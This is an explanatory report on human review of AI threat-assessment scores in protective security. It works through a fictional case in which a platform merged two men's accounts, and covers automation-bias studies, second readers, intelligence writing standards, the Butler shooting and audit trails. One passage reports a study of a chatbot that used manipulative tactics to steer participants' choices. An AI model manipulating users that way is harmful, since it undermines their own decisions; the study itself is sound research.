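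The platform has merged the electrician's accounts with those of another man named Neil Garrity, who wrote the posts about the rifle and the shooting. It also has no record of the electrician's visit to the governor's office nine days ago, which appears only in a paper log at the front desk. The analyst who opens the file is unaware of both problems.

### Judging before seeing the score

The analyst first reads the six emails, with the score and summary hidden, and writes down her judgement. Garrity is fixated on his licence and has made no threat, but one email mentions Thursday and she can't tell what he intends to do. She rates her concern as medium.

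In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested 150 people in Spain to see whether judging a case before seeing an AI's verdict improves accuracy. Participants read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave its own verdict, which contradicted the statements in the last case. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first.

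The advantage didn't last once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong verdict and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 accepted the AI's verdict and 32 stuck to the right answer, so the other 32 must have moved to "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that judging first no longer helped once people saw the AI's mistake.

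AI suggestions also influence experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, whether or not the AI's was better. It also found a stronger effect under time pressure.

The first judgement is therefore most useful as a record. The analyst should not be able to edit it after the score appears, and another person should review the case if the judgement and the score differ widely. Agudo and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and a third party settles disagreements.

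Hiding the score isn't enough if analysts know that they only receive files scoring above 60. Garrity's analyst can guess that he scored high before reading his file. Mixing some low-scoring files into her queue would make that guess less reliable.

How the software presents its findings also matters. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. They chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man involved might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. Biased recommendations swayed both groups, but flags that only described a risk did not. This suggests that showing an analyst "three posts mention a rifle" is safer than showing her "interview within 24 hours", and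 she can also check the statement about the posts.

### Opening the original messages

The summary in Garrity's file states that he plans to confront the governor on Thursday. In the email, he writes that he will be at the capitol "with everyone else you put out of work" and that the governor will have to look at them. He seems to be describing a protest, but the summary omits the words that suggest this.

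Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how well people catch mistakes like this. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants checked them against the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or another AI's explanation. The figures in the last column are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

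| Checked against | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 72% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 65% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 87% | about 40% |

People who saw the AI's explanation worked fastest and missed most of the errors, yet they were as confident as everyone else. The test was somewhat unfavorable to explanations because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, and a model that argued both sides might do less harm.

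The full article gave the highest accuracy when the answer was a list or a summary, so retrieved passages are less suited to checking a threat summary, even though they appear to offer the best trade-off in the table. An analyst can use passages to find the relevant email quickly, but she should then read the whole message around any sentence that her conclusion depends on.

A link to the source doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, as *VArify* (2026) points out. It cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking visualisation. A neat diagram connecting Garrity to the rifle posts could have the same effect.

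### Checking whose posts they are

The analyst next checks whether the man who wrote the emails also wrote the posts. A matching name proves little, so she compares dates, places, photographs and personal details. The account with the rifle shows its owner on a fishing trip two states away on the afternoon of the electrician's licence hearing. She removes that account's posts, and the software's score for the electrician drops from 87 to 38.

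The case for checking identity rests more on logic than on experiments. If the identity is wrong, reading the posts carefully only makes the analyst more certain about the wrong man. The posts still matter, because somebody called Neil Garrity did write that the governor should be shot, and he now needs a separate file.

She also has to mark the old score as an error everywhere it was sent. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, a critique of risk ratings in psychiatry, argues that a high-risk label can anchor every later encounter with a patient and add unjustified weight to decisions about restricting his liberty. An uncorrected score of 87 could affect the electrician in the same way the next time he writes to an official.

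### Looking for what the software could not see

The analyst has so far corrected only the evidence the platform collected. Even if a score of 38 makes the case look ready to close and her review feel thorough, she still has to ask which records the platform never had, such as visitor logs, phone calls to the office, local police knowledge and the views of people who know the man.

The analyst rings the front desk and learns two things that were not in the emails. The receptionist remembers Garrity asking which door the governor uses, and a guard saw him sit in his van opposite the building for forty minutes afterwards. This may be pathway behaviour, so she raises her concern to high.

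AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit that information is missing. In an experiment with more than 800 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced how often participants withheld judgement by about 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points, or by 11 when participants had a stake in being right. Having a stake did not noticeably restore their willingness to say they didn't know. A review form should therefore offer "cannot tell" as an answer and have the analyst state which missing fact would settle the matter and who will find it.

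### Writing down another explanation

Garrity may have been looking for a place to attack the governor, or he may have wanted to deliver a letter by hand after six emails brought no reply. The wait in the van fits either explanation. The receptionist recalls an envelope, which fits a delivery better, although an attacker could carry one too.

Writing down both explanations helps mainly by showing which facts would distinguish them. The analyst notes that she needs to know whether he asked anyone to take the envelope, whether he has recently acquired a weapon, and whether the organisers of Thursday's protest are expecting him. Without a second explanation, she would probably have looked only for more signs of planning.

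*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that withholding a recommendation makes people consider and weigh different options, though most such designs still explain only the machine's own answer. This supports asking analysts for written alternatives before the software offers one, but the paper makes a design argument and does not measure how many errors those alternatives would catch.

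### Giving reasons for agreeing

Many systems require a reason only when a person overrides the score. Agudo and colleagues report that officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. As with VioGén, such high agreement may be justified, but no one can tell when officials accept a score with a click and give no reason.

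Another reason to scrutinise agreement between the analyst and the software is that a matching score feels like confirmation, even if both have made the same mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement.

Garrity's analyst now places him near the top of the queue, as the platform originally did. But she based her rating on a visit missing from the platform's data, while the platform's rating came from another man's posts. If she only clicks "agree", the next reader will assume that Garrity owns a rifle. Her reason should include both the evidence that supports her conclusion and the evidence she rejected.

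Requiring analysts to write down a reason will not by itself make them think carefully. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer their choices. Without a warning, they went along with it 72% of the time. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss reduced this to 54%. When they also had to respond to the warning in writing, the figure was 63%, which was not significantly different from having no warning. The difference between the two kinds of warning could also have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a written response does harm. It does suggest keeping the required reason short and specific.

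### Sending hard cases to a second reader

Berger and colleagues tested a simple rule for combining people and AI. One person and the AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If *h* is the chance that a person is right, *a* is the chance that the AI is right, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that the final answer is right = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

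The rule gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second person is also right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 77% of the time, the rule is right 89% of the time.

In practice, people and software do not err independently, because people also tend to misjudge the cases that software gets wrong. Even so, the rule did better than giving people AI advice in all 10 existing sets of human judgements that Berger and colleagues tested it on, which included medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. The average gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In every set, the rule also caught a larger share of the positive cases, such as real cancers, which is important for protective work.

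When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who received the AI's advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The rule did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Nobody knows whether a threat score is that accurate, so an agency should not copy the rule's assumption that agreement between one analyst and the software is enough to decide a case.

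A second reader should also see cases marked "cannot tell", cases that could lead to detention, and a random sample of cases where the analyst and the software agree. Ideally, the second reader sees the evidence without the score or the first analyst's conclusion.

Second readings take staff time. Berger and colleagues needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, which would mean 11 to 25 second readings a day at the Secret Service's rate of about 50 cases a day. The best analysts should do them, because accuracy was 17 points higher when a weak first judge was paired with a strong second judge than when the weak judge was given AI advice.

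Garrity's file qualifies because the analyst's first rating was medium and the score was 87. The second reader agrees that the visit is worrying and notices that the licensing board will rule on Garrity's appeal on Wednesday, the day before the session opens. A refusal would be another loss just before he expects to be near the governor. She recommends that someone talk to him before then.

### Writing it up under Directive 203

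US intelligence agencies share a standard for written assessments, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, introduced it in 2007 and approved the latest revision in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information, so it would not bind a state police unit handling Garrity's emails. The unit could still adopt most of it.

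ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and what might bias it. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm. They should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and what new evidence would change it. Agencies need procedures for correcting errors in personal information.

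Under these rules, an analyst reassessing Garrity would record the receptionist's account of his question about the door as information from a witness. The analyst would label the claim that he wanted to meet the governor there as an assumption, and the claim that he needs an interview before Wednesday as a judgement. The analyst would also state in the new assessment that the earlier one relied on another man's posts.

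The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how solid the basis for that estimate is. An analyst who writes that Garrity is likely to be at the capitol on Thursday has to use another sentence to add that her confidence is only moderate because nobody has spoken to him. National Intelligence University, a US government institution, notes that agencies have struggled with confidence levels and use the term inconsistently because the directive did not define them.

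The directive's scale of likelihood fits protective work badly. Its lowest band, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. In the hypothetical base-rate example, a flagged person had a 1.8% chance of attacking, 18 times the average for all the files. The analyst would have to call that "almost no chance", and a busy official might close the case. The typical unflagged person's chance, 0.01%, is below the scale's minimum. For an attack, "about 1 in 55, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the average file" is clearer, provided that the agency has some basis for the numbers. The verbal scale works better for more ordinary questions, such as whether the person will turn up on Thursday.

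The directive sets out what a good assessment contains. It contains no evidence that analysts who follow it make fewer mistakes, but following it makes some mistakes easier for readers to spot.

### Reviewing cases the software did not flag

An analyst reviewed the electrician only because the platform had at first mixed him up with the other Neil Garrity. Otherwise he would have scored 38, no analyst would have opened his file, and nobody would have asked the front desk about him.

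Reviewing alerts can't find dangerous people the system failed to flag, so analysts also have to read some of the files below the threshold. When attackers are rare, a random sample of those files can easily miss them. The hypothetical agency cleared 9,491 people, one of whom was dangerous, and a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including that person. If a random sample of *n* files contains no missed cases, the true share of missed cases could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 300 files that is 1%, or about 95 of the people cleared.

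Random sampling is much better at finding common faults. If 5% of the cleared files omit a visit recorded elsewhere, a sample of 300 should contain about 15 such files, which is enough to show that the platform needs the visitor logs.

Analysts should also pick some files deliberately, such as those just below the threshold and those of people who post little online. They can also start with everyone who has turned up uninvited at the governor's office and check what score each person received. This would have found the electrician even if he had never scored above 38, and it takes much less work than reading thousands of files.

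### Techniques that failed or cost too much

Researchers call steps that make people think before accepting AI advice "cognitive forcing". The best-known early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had 199 participants and found that these steps reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. People who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most, so the steps may be less effective for the analysts who most need them.

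*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the same techniques also made people reject more correct advice, leaving them no significantly better off than people without AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that participants often found the most effective techniques frustrating or cumbersome. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more patient. But *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions doctors growing tired of alerts, and cites research in which forcing techniques may have made automation bias worse.

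Simpler measures have a mixed record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the AI generated with low confidence, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

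An agency should therefore reserve the full procedure for files where a mistake would be serious. For the rest, a short warning about a specific weakness is more promising than a general disclaimer. Had the file included the warning "These posts come from two accounts matched by name only," Garrity's analyst would have known what to check.

### Time, training and the authority to disagree

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for effective human oversight. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to do the job properly.

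An analyst who has four hours to review forty files can spend six minutes on each. In the study by Irons and colleagues, checking one answer against the full article took about 46 seconds. At that rate, checking a summary with 20 factual statements would take about 15 minutes, not counting any phone calls. Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on mistakes the AI was prone to make.

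To divide a large caseload sensibly, analysts need to know where the software tends to fail. Training should cover its measured error rates, the records it cannot access, and past cases in which it matched the wrong person. People do use such information. The West Point cadets, for example, gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. Directive 203 requires annual training in its standards, which would be a reasonable minimum for a protective agency too.

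Analysts need the authority to lower a score as well as raise it, and disagreeing with a score shouldn't take more paperwork than accepting it. But lowering a high score can be dangerous. If Garrity's analyst had stopped after removing the other man's posts, she would have had good reason to close his case. A second reader should check any large change, in either direction, before it takes effect.

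Analysts also have to stay skilled enough for their disagreement to be useful. Their skill can fade, as it did among the clinicians looking for tumours. Making a first judgement without the score gives analysts some practice on every file, and new staff should assess complete cases by themselves before they start using the platform. When an agency has no time for any of this, it should list the file as unreviewed so that nobody later treats a six-minute look as a second opinion.

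## How should officials use an assessment that AI helped to produce?

An assessment is useful only if the person acting on it understands it, and that person usually has little time. Suppose the analyst assessing Neil Garrity, the fictional electrician, had skipped her review and passed on the platform's score of 87. The agency's dashboard shows every score above 80 in red. A deputy sees the red entry and writes in the morning briefing that "a high-risk individual plans to confront the governor on Thursday". The head of the governor's security reads this and orders officers to detain Garrity at the capitol. The order is based on another man's posts, but nothing in the briefing would lead the head of security to suspect this.

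### How doubt gets lost

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied how doubts about AI reach senior officials in UK national security. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute, on behalf of the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. They gathered the views of 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials.

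Hughes and colleagues found that each stage of reporting removes some detail about uncertainty. An analyst might start with a model's error rates, the origin of its training data, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags). They recommend reducing these to two measures, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single confidence rating. The analyst uses that rating to help choose the wording of the final assessment.

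Ministers can't study error rates, so some simplification is unavoidable, but a single figure can badly mislead them when attacks are rare. The hypothetical tool from the base-rate example was right about 9,499 of 10,000 people, so an agency could truthfully call it 95% accurate. An official who heard that figure would probably think a flagged man was very likely to attack, when the chance was 1.8%. Officials need to know how often a flag is right, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

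Replacing numbers with words loses more detail. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven verbal bands, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain". Like the lowest band in Directive 203, "remote chance" is too broad to be much use for judging how likely an attack is. The government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

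There is some evidence against expressing probabilities in words. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that verbal probabilities distorted decisions even when people understood what numbers the words meant. People valued uncertain options less at medium and high likelihoods, and responded less rationally at high ones. The paper recommends numbers where they are available. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found precise measures of AI uncertainty hard to interpret and act on. A sensible compromise is to give a number when the agency has data to support it, and otherwise to state that the risk can't be quantified.

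Showing officials the software's output directly doesn't solve the problem, because they may stop asking what the analyst thinks. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research on experts who presented a model's forecasts directly to lay people. The forecasts made the future look so certain that the audience no longer saw a need for the experts. A head of security who sees a red entry on a shared dashboard could react the same way.

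### What the official needs to be told

The UK and the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA) have both published standards for written assessments, and they agree on most points. Applied to a threat case, they suggest that an official should learn five things:

- Which statements came from software, and what it is known to get wrong. IALEIA's *Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026) asks analysts who use AI to document the model's limitations and watch for automation bias.
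- Which sources the main judgement depends on. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) also requires analysts to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement.
- How confident the analyst is, and why. UK confidence ratings depend on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or fast-changing the situation is.
- What is missing, and who could find it out.
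- Whether the analyst agreed with the software. If she didn't, the official needs her reason as well as the score.

After a proper review, the head of security might receive this note:

> Neil Garrity, an electrician who lost his licence, has sent the governor six angry emails, none containing a threat. Nine days ago he asked the receptionist which door the governor uses, then sat in his van opposite the building for forty minutes. He may only have wanted to deliver a letter. The analyst's concern is high, but her confidence is only moderate because nobody has spoken to him and we don't know whether he has a weapon. The AI platform first scored him at 87 using another man's posts. It now scores him at 38, but it has no record of the visit. The licensing board rules on his appeal on Wednesday. We recommend an interview before then.

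The note takes less than a minute to read, and it would be hard to turn into an order to detain him.

Officials don't need to hear about every use of AI. Hughes and colleagues point out that describing a minor use could clutter a report, or lead the reader to give the tool more weight than other sources. A workable rule is to tell the official about AI use when the recommendation would change if the software's contribution turned out to be wrong.

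A specific caveat, such as "The platform matched these accounts by name only", is more useful to an official than a general label such as "AI-assisted" because it identifies what might be wrong. The label alone is probably not enough. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels on AI-written policy messages with 1,601 people, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concludes from such work that labelling a text may not change how persuasive it is.

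### How senior officials reacted to AI intelligence

In Hughes and colleagues' exercise, the 16 officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using the output of an invented AI classifier. They questioned the output much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted support from sources that people could interpret. They thought the output was useful for starting an investigation but not enough by itself for high-stakes action.

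Participants' knowledge of AI varied widely. Those with technical expertise led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant, who said "I know so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered briefing, with an assessment anyone can understand, technical details on request, and a short optional session with an expert just before a major decision.

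The exercise is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about protective security. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study also excluded operational decisions and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants, which are closer to what a head of security does. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. That would be a mistake unless the software had also become more reliable. They cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as new data became less like the training data. An official should therefore ask when someone last tested the tool.

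### Matching the response to the evidence

An official who receives an assessment can respond in several ways, which require different evidence. The table shows one way to match the evidence to the response, based on how much harm the response does if the person assessed is harmless.

| Response | Harm if the person is harmless | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Some loss of privacy | A high score or one credible report, with a date to stop |
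| Interview | Embarrassment, possibly trouble at work | An analyst has confirmed the person's identity and read the original messages |
| Refer to health services | Stigma, unwanted contact | Signs of illness or distress, preferably from someone who has spoken to the person |
| Add protection | Very little | A plausible threat, even without a suspect |
| Restrict or arrest | Loss of liberty, perhaps a job | Verified conduct that points to an attack or a crime |

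A high score may justify a closer look because a closer look can show that the score was wrong. If an analyst spends an hour reviewing a harmless man's file, the agency loses an hour and learns that he is harmless. Detaining him would harm him immediately and might give him a new grievance. The threshold calculation in the base-rate example leads to the same conclusion.

A score is also poor evidence for an arrest because it summarizes other evidence. If the software based the score on a man's threats, the official should read the threats. If nobody can identify the basis for the score, the official can't check it or ask the man about it. Once agents have interviewed him, the decision to arrest should rest on what they learned. Otherwise the score can count twice, first as the reason for the interview and then as support for the arrest. The law section covers the tests courts use for relying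 on a score.

Officials should consider health referrals separately, because these depend on whether someone needs help, and a person can need help without being dangerous. Offering him treatment that he can refuse requires much less evidence than committing him involuntarily, which belongs in the last row of the table.

Extra protection is expensive, but it places almost no burden on the subject and can work even if the agency has the wrong suspect. In July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Ten days earlier, senior Secret Service officials had learned of a classified threat to Trump that was unrelated to the gunman or the rally, and they arranged for counter-snipers at all his later campaign events. According to GAO's *Gaps in Policy and Threat Information Sharing* (2025), Trump would probably not have had the counter-snipers who killed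 the gunman if officials had not acted on that threat.

### The argument from urgency

Checking an assessment takes time, and an attacker may act before the check is finished. A killing cannot be undone, whereas someone wrongly detained for a few hours can receive an apology and compensation. An official who waits while an analyst makes phone calls may also have to explain later why they did not act on a score of 87.

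The risk of waiting to act on an assessment depends on how soon the danger would arise. It is roughly *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the person will attack and *q* is the share of that risk that falls within the delay. Suppose a flagged man has a 1.8% chance of attacking within a year. If the risk is spread evenly, waiting a day carries a risk of about 1 in 20,000. If the protectee is visiting his town only tonight and half the risk falls in the next few hours, waiting through those hours carries a risk of 0.9%, about 180 times as high.

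Even 0.9% is far below the 9% that detention required in the base-rate example, but it could easily justify moving a guard to the door, changing the protectee's route or sending an officer to talk to the man. Urgency therefore supports quick measures that the agency can reverse. Stronger measures need evidence that raises *p*, usually evidence of what the person is doing.

At Butler, local police snipers saw the gunman, Thomas Crooks, with a rangefinder at 5:38 p.m., and he fired at 6:11. The Senate Homeland Security Committee notes that he used the rangefinder before Trump began speaking. Officers could have questioned Crooks because of this, and agents could have kept Trump off the stage until they had. Neither step required a risk score or proof that Crooks was an attacker.

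### Default levels of trust in air defence

Air-defence crews face greater urgency and may have only moments to decide whether to fire, so military organisations settle in advance how far crews should trust the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without human input, and both let a person stop an engagement, but the Army and Navy used them differently.

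Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot air defense system, mainly because crews had so little time to stop ballistic missiles. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, but human approval had become close to automatic, and a crew member approved an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

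The Navy preferred to have people make decisions. Several trained sailors helped to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy could fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct output from the ship's Aegis system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. They had reported that the plane was a military aircraft and was descending, when it was actually climbing. The ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

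These cases show that either default can fail, but we can't tell which is safer because there are only a few accidents to compare and both systems have otherwise served successfully for decades. The Navy manual came out three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

Sailors following the manual were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not give the correct identification signal and time was short. That may make sense for a ship under attack, but a similar rule would be risky in threat assessment because officials would treat missing information as a sign of danger. For example, a man would seem more dangerous just because nobody could reach his family.

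Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the machine should have control. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy learns within seconds whether a launch has worked, whereas a protective agency may never learn whether a threat score was right.

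A protective agency should set a default for whether each type of response needs a person's approval. Software could add a case to a watch list or alert a supervisor without waiting for approval. An interview or anything more coercive should require a person's decision, based on more than the software's score. If nobody answers an urgent alert within a few minutes, it should go to the next person on duty.

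### Why warnings did not reach the planners at Butler

These defaults help only if information reaches the people who can use it. On 3 July 2024, intelligence agencies gave the Secret Service the classified threat information about Trump, which concerned an Iranian plot, according to The Washington Times (2025). Senior officials in charge of protective operations arranged for leaders of Trump's protection team to read it, but most of the people designing security for Butler learned nothing about it.

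GAO found that the agent responsible for the site, the head of the Pittsburgh field office and the agent assigned to gather intelligence for the rally had not received the information. Neither had the state and local police guarding the area around the building from which Crooks fired. The lead agent for the visit had heard a vague version from a supervisor, but did not share it with all her colleagues because she thought it might be classified.

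The Secret Service could have asked for a less classified version of the information to share more widely. Officials told GAO that they didn't ask because the threat was general and did not mention Butler. Managers also tended to share classified information only within their own chains of command. Parts of the agency still disagree about which senior executives heard that the information was available.

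The head of the Pittsburgh office said if he had known, he would have asked for ballistic glass, more protection against drones and a full counter-sniper advance team. Local police said they would have secured the area differently. They all said this after a shooting, so they may have exaggerated what they would have done. Several agents told GAO that they were unlikely to ask for equipment they needed if they expected a refusal, so the information alone might not have been enough.

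Communication failed again on the day of the shooting. Local police sent photographs of Crooks to Secret Service counter-snipers at 5:45 p.m., 26 minutes before he fired. But the inspector general found that Secret Service agents missed more than 100 radio transmissions from local officers, who were using a separate communications room, according to NOTUS's *The Secret Service Risked ‘Mission Effectiveness’ with Understaffing, Watchdog Says*. The service received only five phone calls and three texts about Crooks.

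### Would AI have helped?

AI would probably have helped little with the classified threat. Software could have compared the threat with Trump's schedule and listed everyone planning his next events. But the same secrecy rules apply to software as to staff, and the intelligence agencies would still have had to approve a less secret version of the information, which can take from a few hours to a week. At most, the software might have shown the Pittsburgh office that a relevant threat existed and whom to ask about it.

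Collecting more public material would not have fixed this either. On the morning of the rally, the local emergency service found a social media post about threats to Trump and sent it to the agent handling intelligence, who passed it to members of the planning team. The planners had received the kind of material that AI platforms are good at finding, but not the classified warning.

The missed radio messages are a better case for AI. Current software could transcribe local police radio, group the reports about one man and send them to the agents beside the protectee. That might have prompted someone to delay Trump's speech, although no published test shows how well such a system works in the noise of a rally. Putting local officers and agents in the same room is simpler, and after the shooting the Secret Service made its lead agent responsible for making sure the right people are in the command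 post.

Software might also have detected a pattern in past incidents. Crooks flew a drone near the site for about 11 minutes on the day of the shooting. According to DroneXL (2026), a later GAO report found that the Secret Service had recorded three drone incidents around protectees between 2015 and 2021 without changing its policy on civilian drones. The agency already had records of those incidents, so better software would have helped only if it had led someone to act on them.

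Adding alerts could make matters worse. The Secret Service secured about 6,100 visits in 2024, or 17 a day, and its threat caseload has grown since then. If a platform sent every possibly relevant case to every planning team, agents would soon skim the warnings, much as Kevin Dye's corporate team could not keep up with its Dataminr alerts. Each warning should go to a named person, include a change that person might make and require a reply. The agency can then judge the platform by how many warnings led someone to change a security plan, which is a better measure than the number of alerts sent.

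## What should the audit trail record, and what can it show?

An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the system produced, what people did with it, and why. For example, an agency can count how many warnings changed a security plan only if somebody stored both the warnings and the changes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs, which are whatever the software writes out, from audit records, which are evidence with its own rules on retention, access and integrity.

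No published study appears to test audit trails in protective work. Guidance comes mostly from data protection, cybersecurity and content moderation, and much of it relies on reasoning rather than measured results.

### The fields of a usable record

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes testing whether a field belongs in the audit trail by leaving it out and checking whether a later reader could still explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. The table applies this test to the file on Neil Garrity, the fictional electrician.

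| What to record | Question it answers | Entry in Garrity's file |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen, with sources | What did the software and the analyst have to go on? | Six emails; posts from two accounts matched by name only; no visitor log |
| System and model version | Which software produced the score? | Platform release, model version and date |
| Settings and prompt | What did the agency ask the software to do? | Review threshold of 60; full text of the instruction to summarise |
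| Score and explanation | What did the software conclude? | 87, with the original summary; later 38 |
| Judgement before seeing the score | What did the analyst think independently? | Medium; cannot tell what he plans for Thursday |
| Judgement after seeing it | What changed her mind? | High, because of his visit to the office |
| Time spent and items opened | Could she have checked the evidence? | 50 minutes; all six emails; one call to the front desk |
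| Reasons | What did she accept and reject? | Rejected the rifle posts as another man's; relied on the receptionist and guard |
| Decision and decision-maker | Who acted, and with what authority? | Head of security ordered an interview before Wednesday |
| Limits and review date | What does the decision not establish, and when does it lapse? | No grounds for detention; look again after the licensing board rules |
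| Later outcome | What did anyone learn afterwards? | Pending: whether he had a letter or a weapon |

The row on limits is easy to overlook. Brandes argues that people read official labels too broadly, so that "accepted" comes to mean "true". In a threat file, "high concern" can come to mean "dangerous man" within a few readings. A sentence stating what the label does not establish makes this misreading harder.

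The record also has to include what the decision-maker saw. If the head of security read only a red score of 87 on a dashboard, storing the analyst's careful note would give a false picture of how he decided. *The Agent Operating System* lists the information shown to the person, along with their identity, authority, decision, the time and any changes.

People should make entries in the audit trail as they work, because a reader can't easily tell whether an account written a week later is honest or an excuse. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) stresses recording what actually occurs, since daily practice often departs from the official procedure. An agency's manual may require analysts to judge a case before seeing the score, for example, but only the recorded times of both steps can show that an analyst did so.

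Some of the most important choices are made before any case is opened. Cobbe and colleagues would therefore also keep records of why the organisation bought the system, what data trained it, how developers tested it and how they defined success. A protective agency needs these records for each system, including who set the threshold at 60 and how many missed cases they expected. Without them, an investigator could reconstruct everything the analyst did but not learn why other files never reached her.

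### Full forms and empty answers

Software can check whether a record has every required section, but that is a weak test. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented decision records, each version containing one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had problems such as blank answers or a rule that cited evidence missing from the record. Because Brandes designed both the defects and the format, the result illustrates what such a check can miss, but not how often it would miss defects in real records.

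Real records can be just as uninformative. Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content. In 18 of them, the platform wrote nothing in free text about why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the explanations and Brandes checked the results, so another reader might reach a somewhat different count. Content moderators handle far more cases than threat analysts, but an agency that requires a reason for every decision should still expect many entries like "score consistent with file", which would fit almost any case.

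A supervisor can test whether a written reason is specific to the case by asking whether it would still make sense in somebody else's file. "The posts describe a fishing trip on the day of his licence hearing" passes because it would not make sense in another file.

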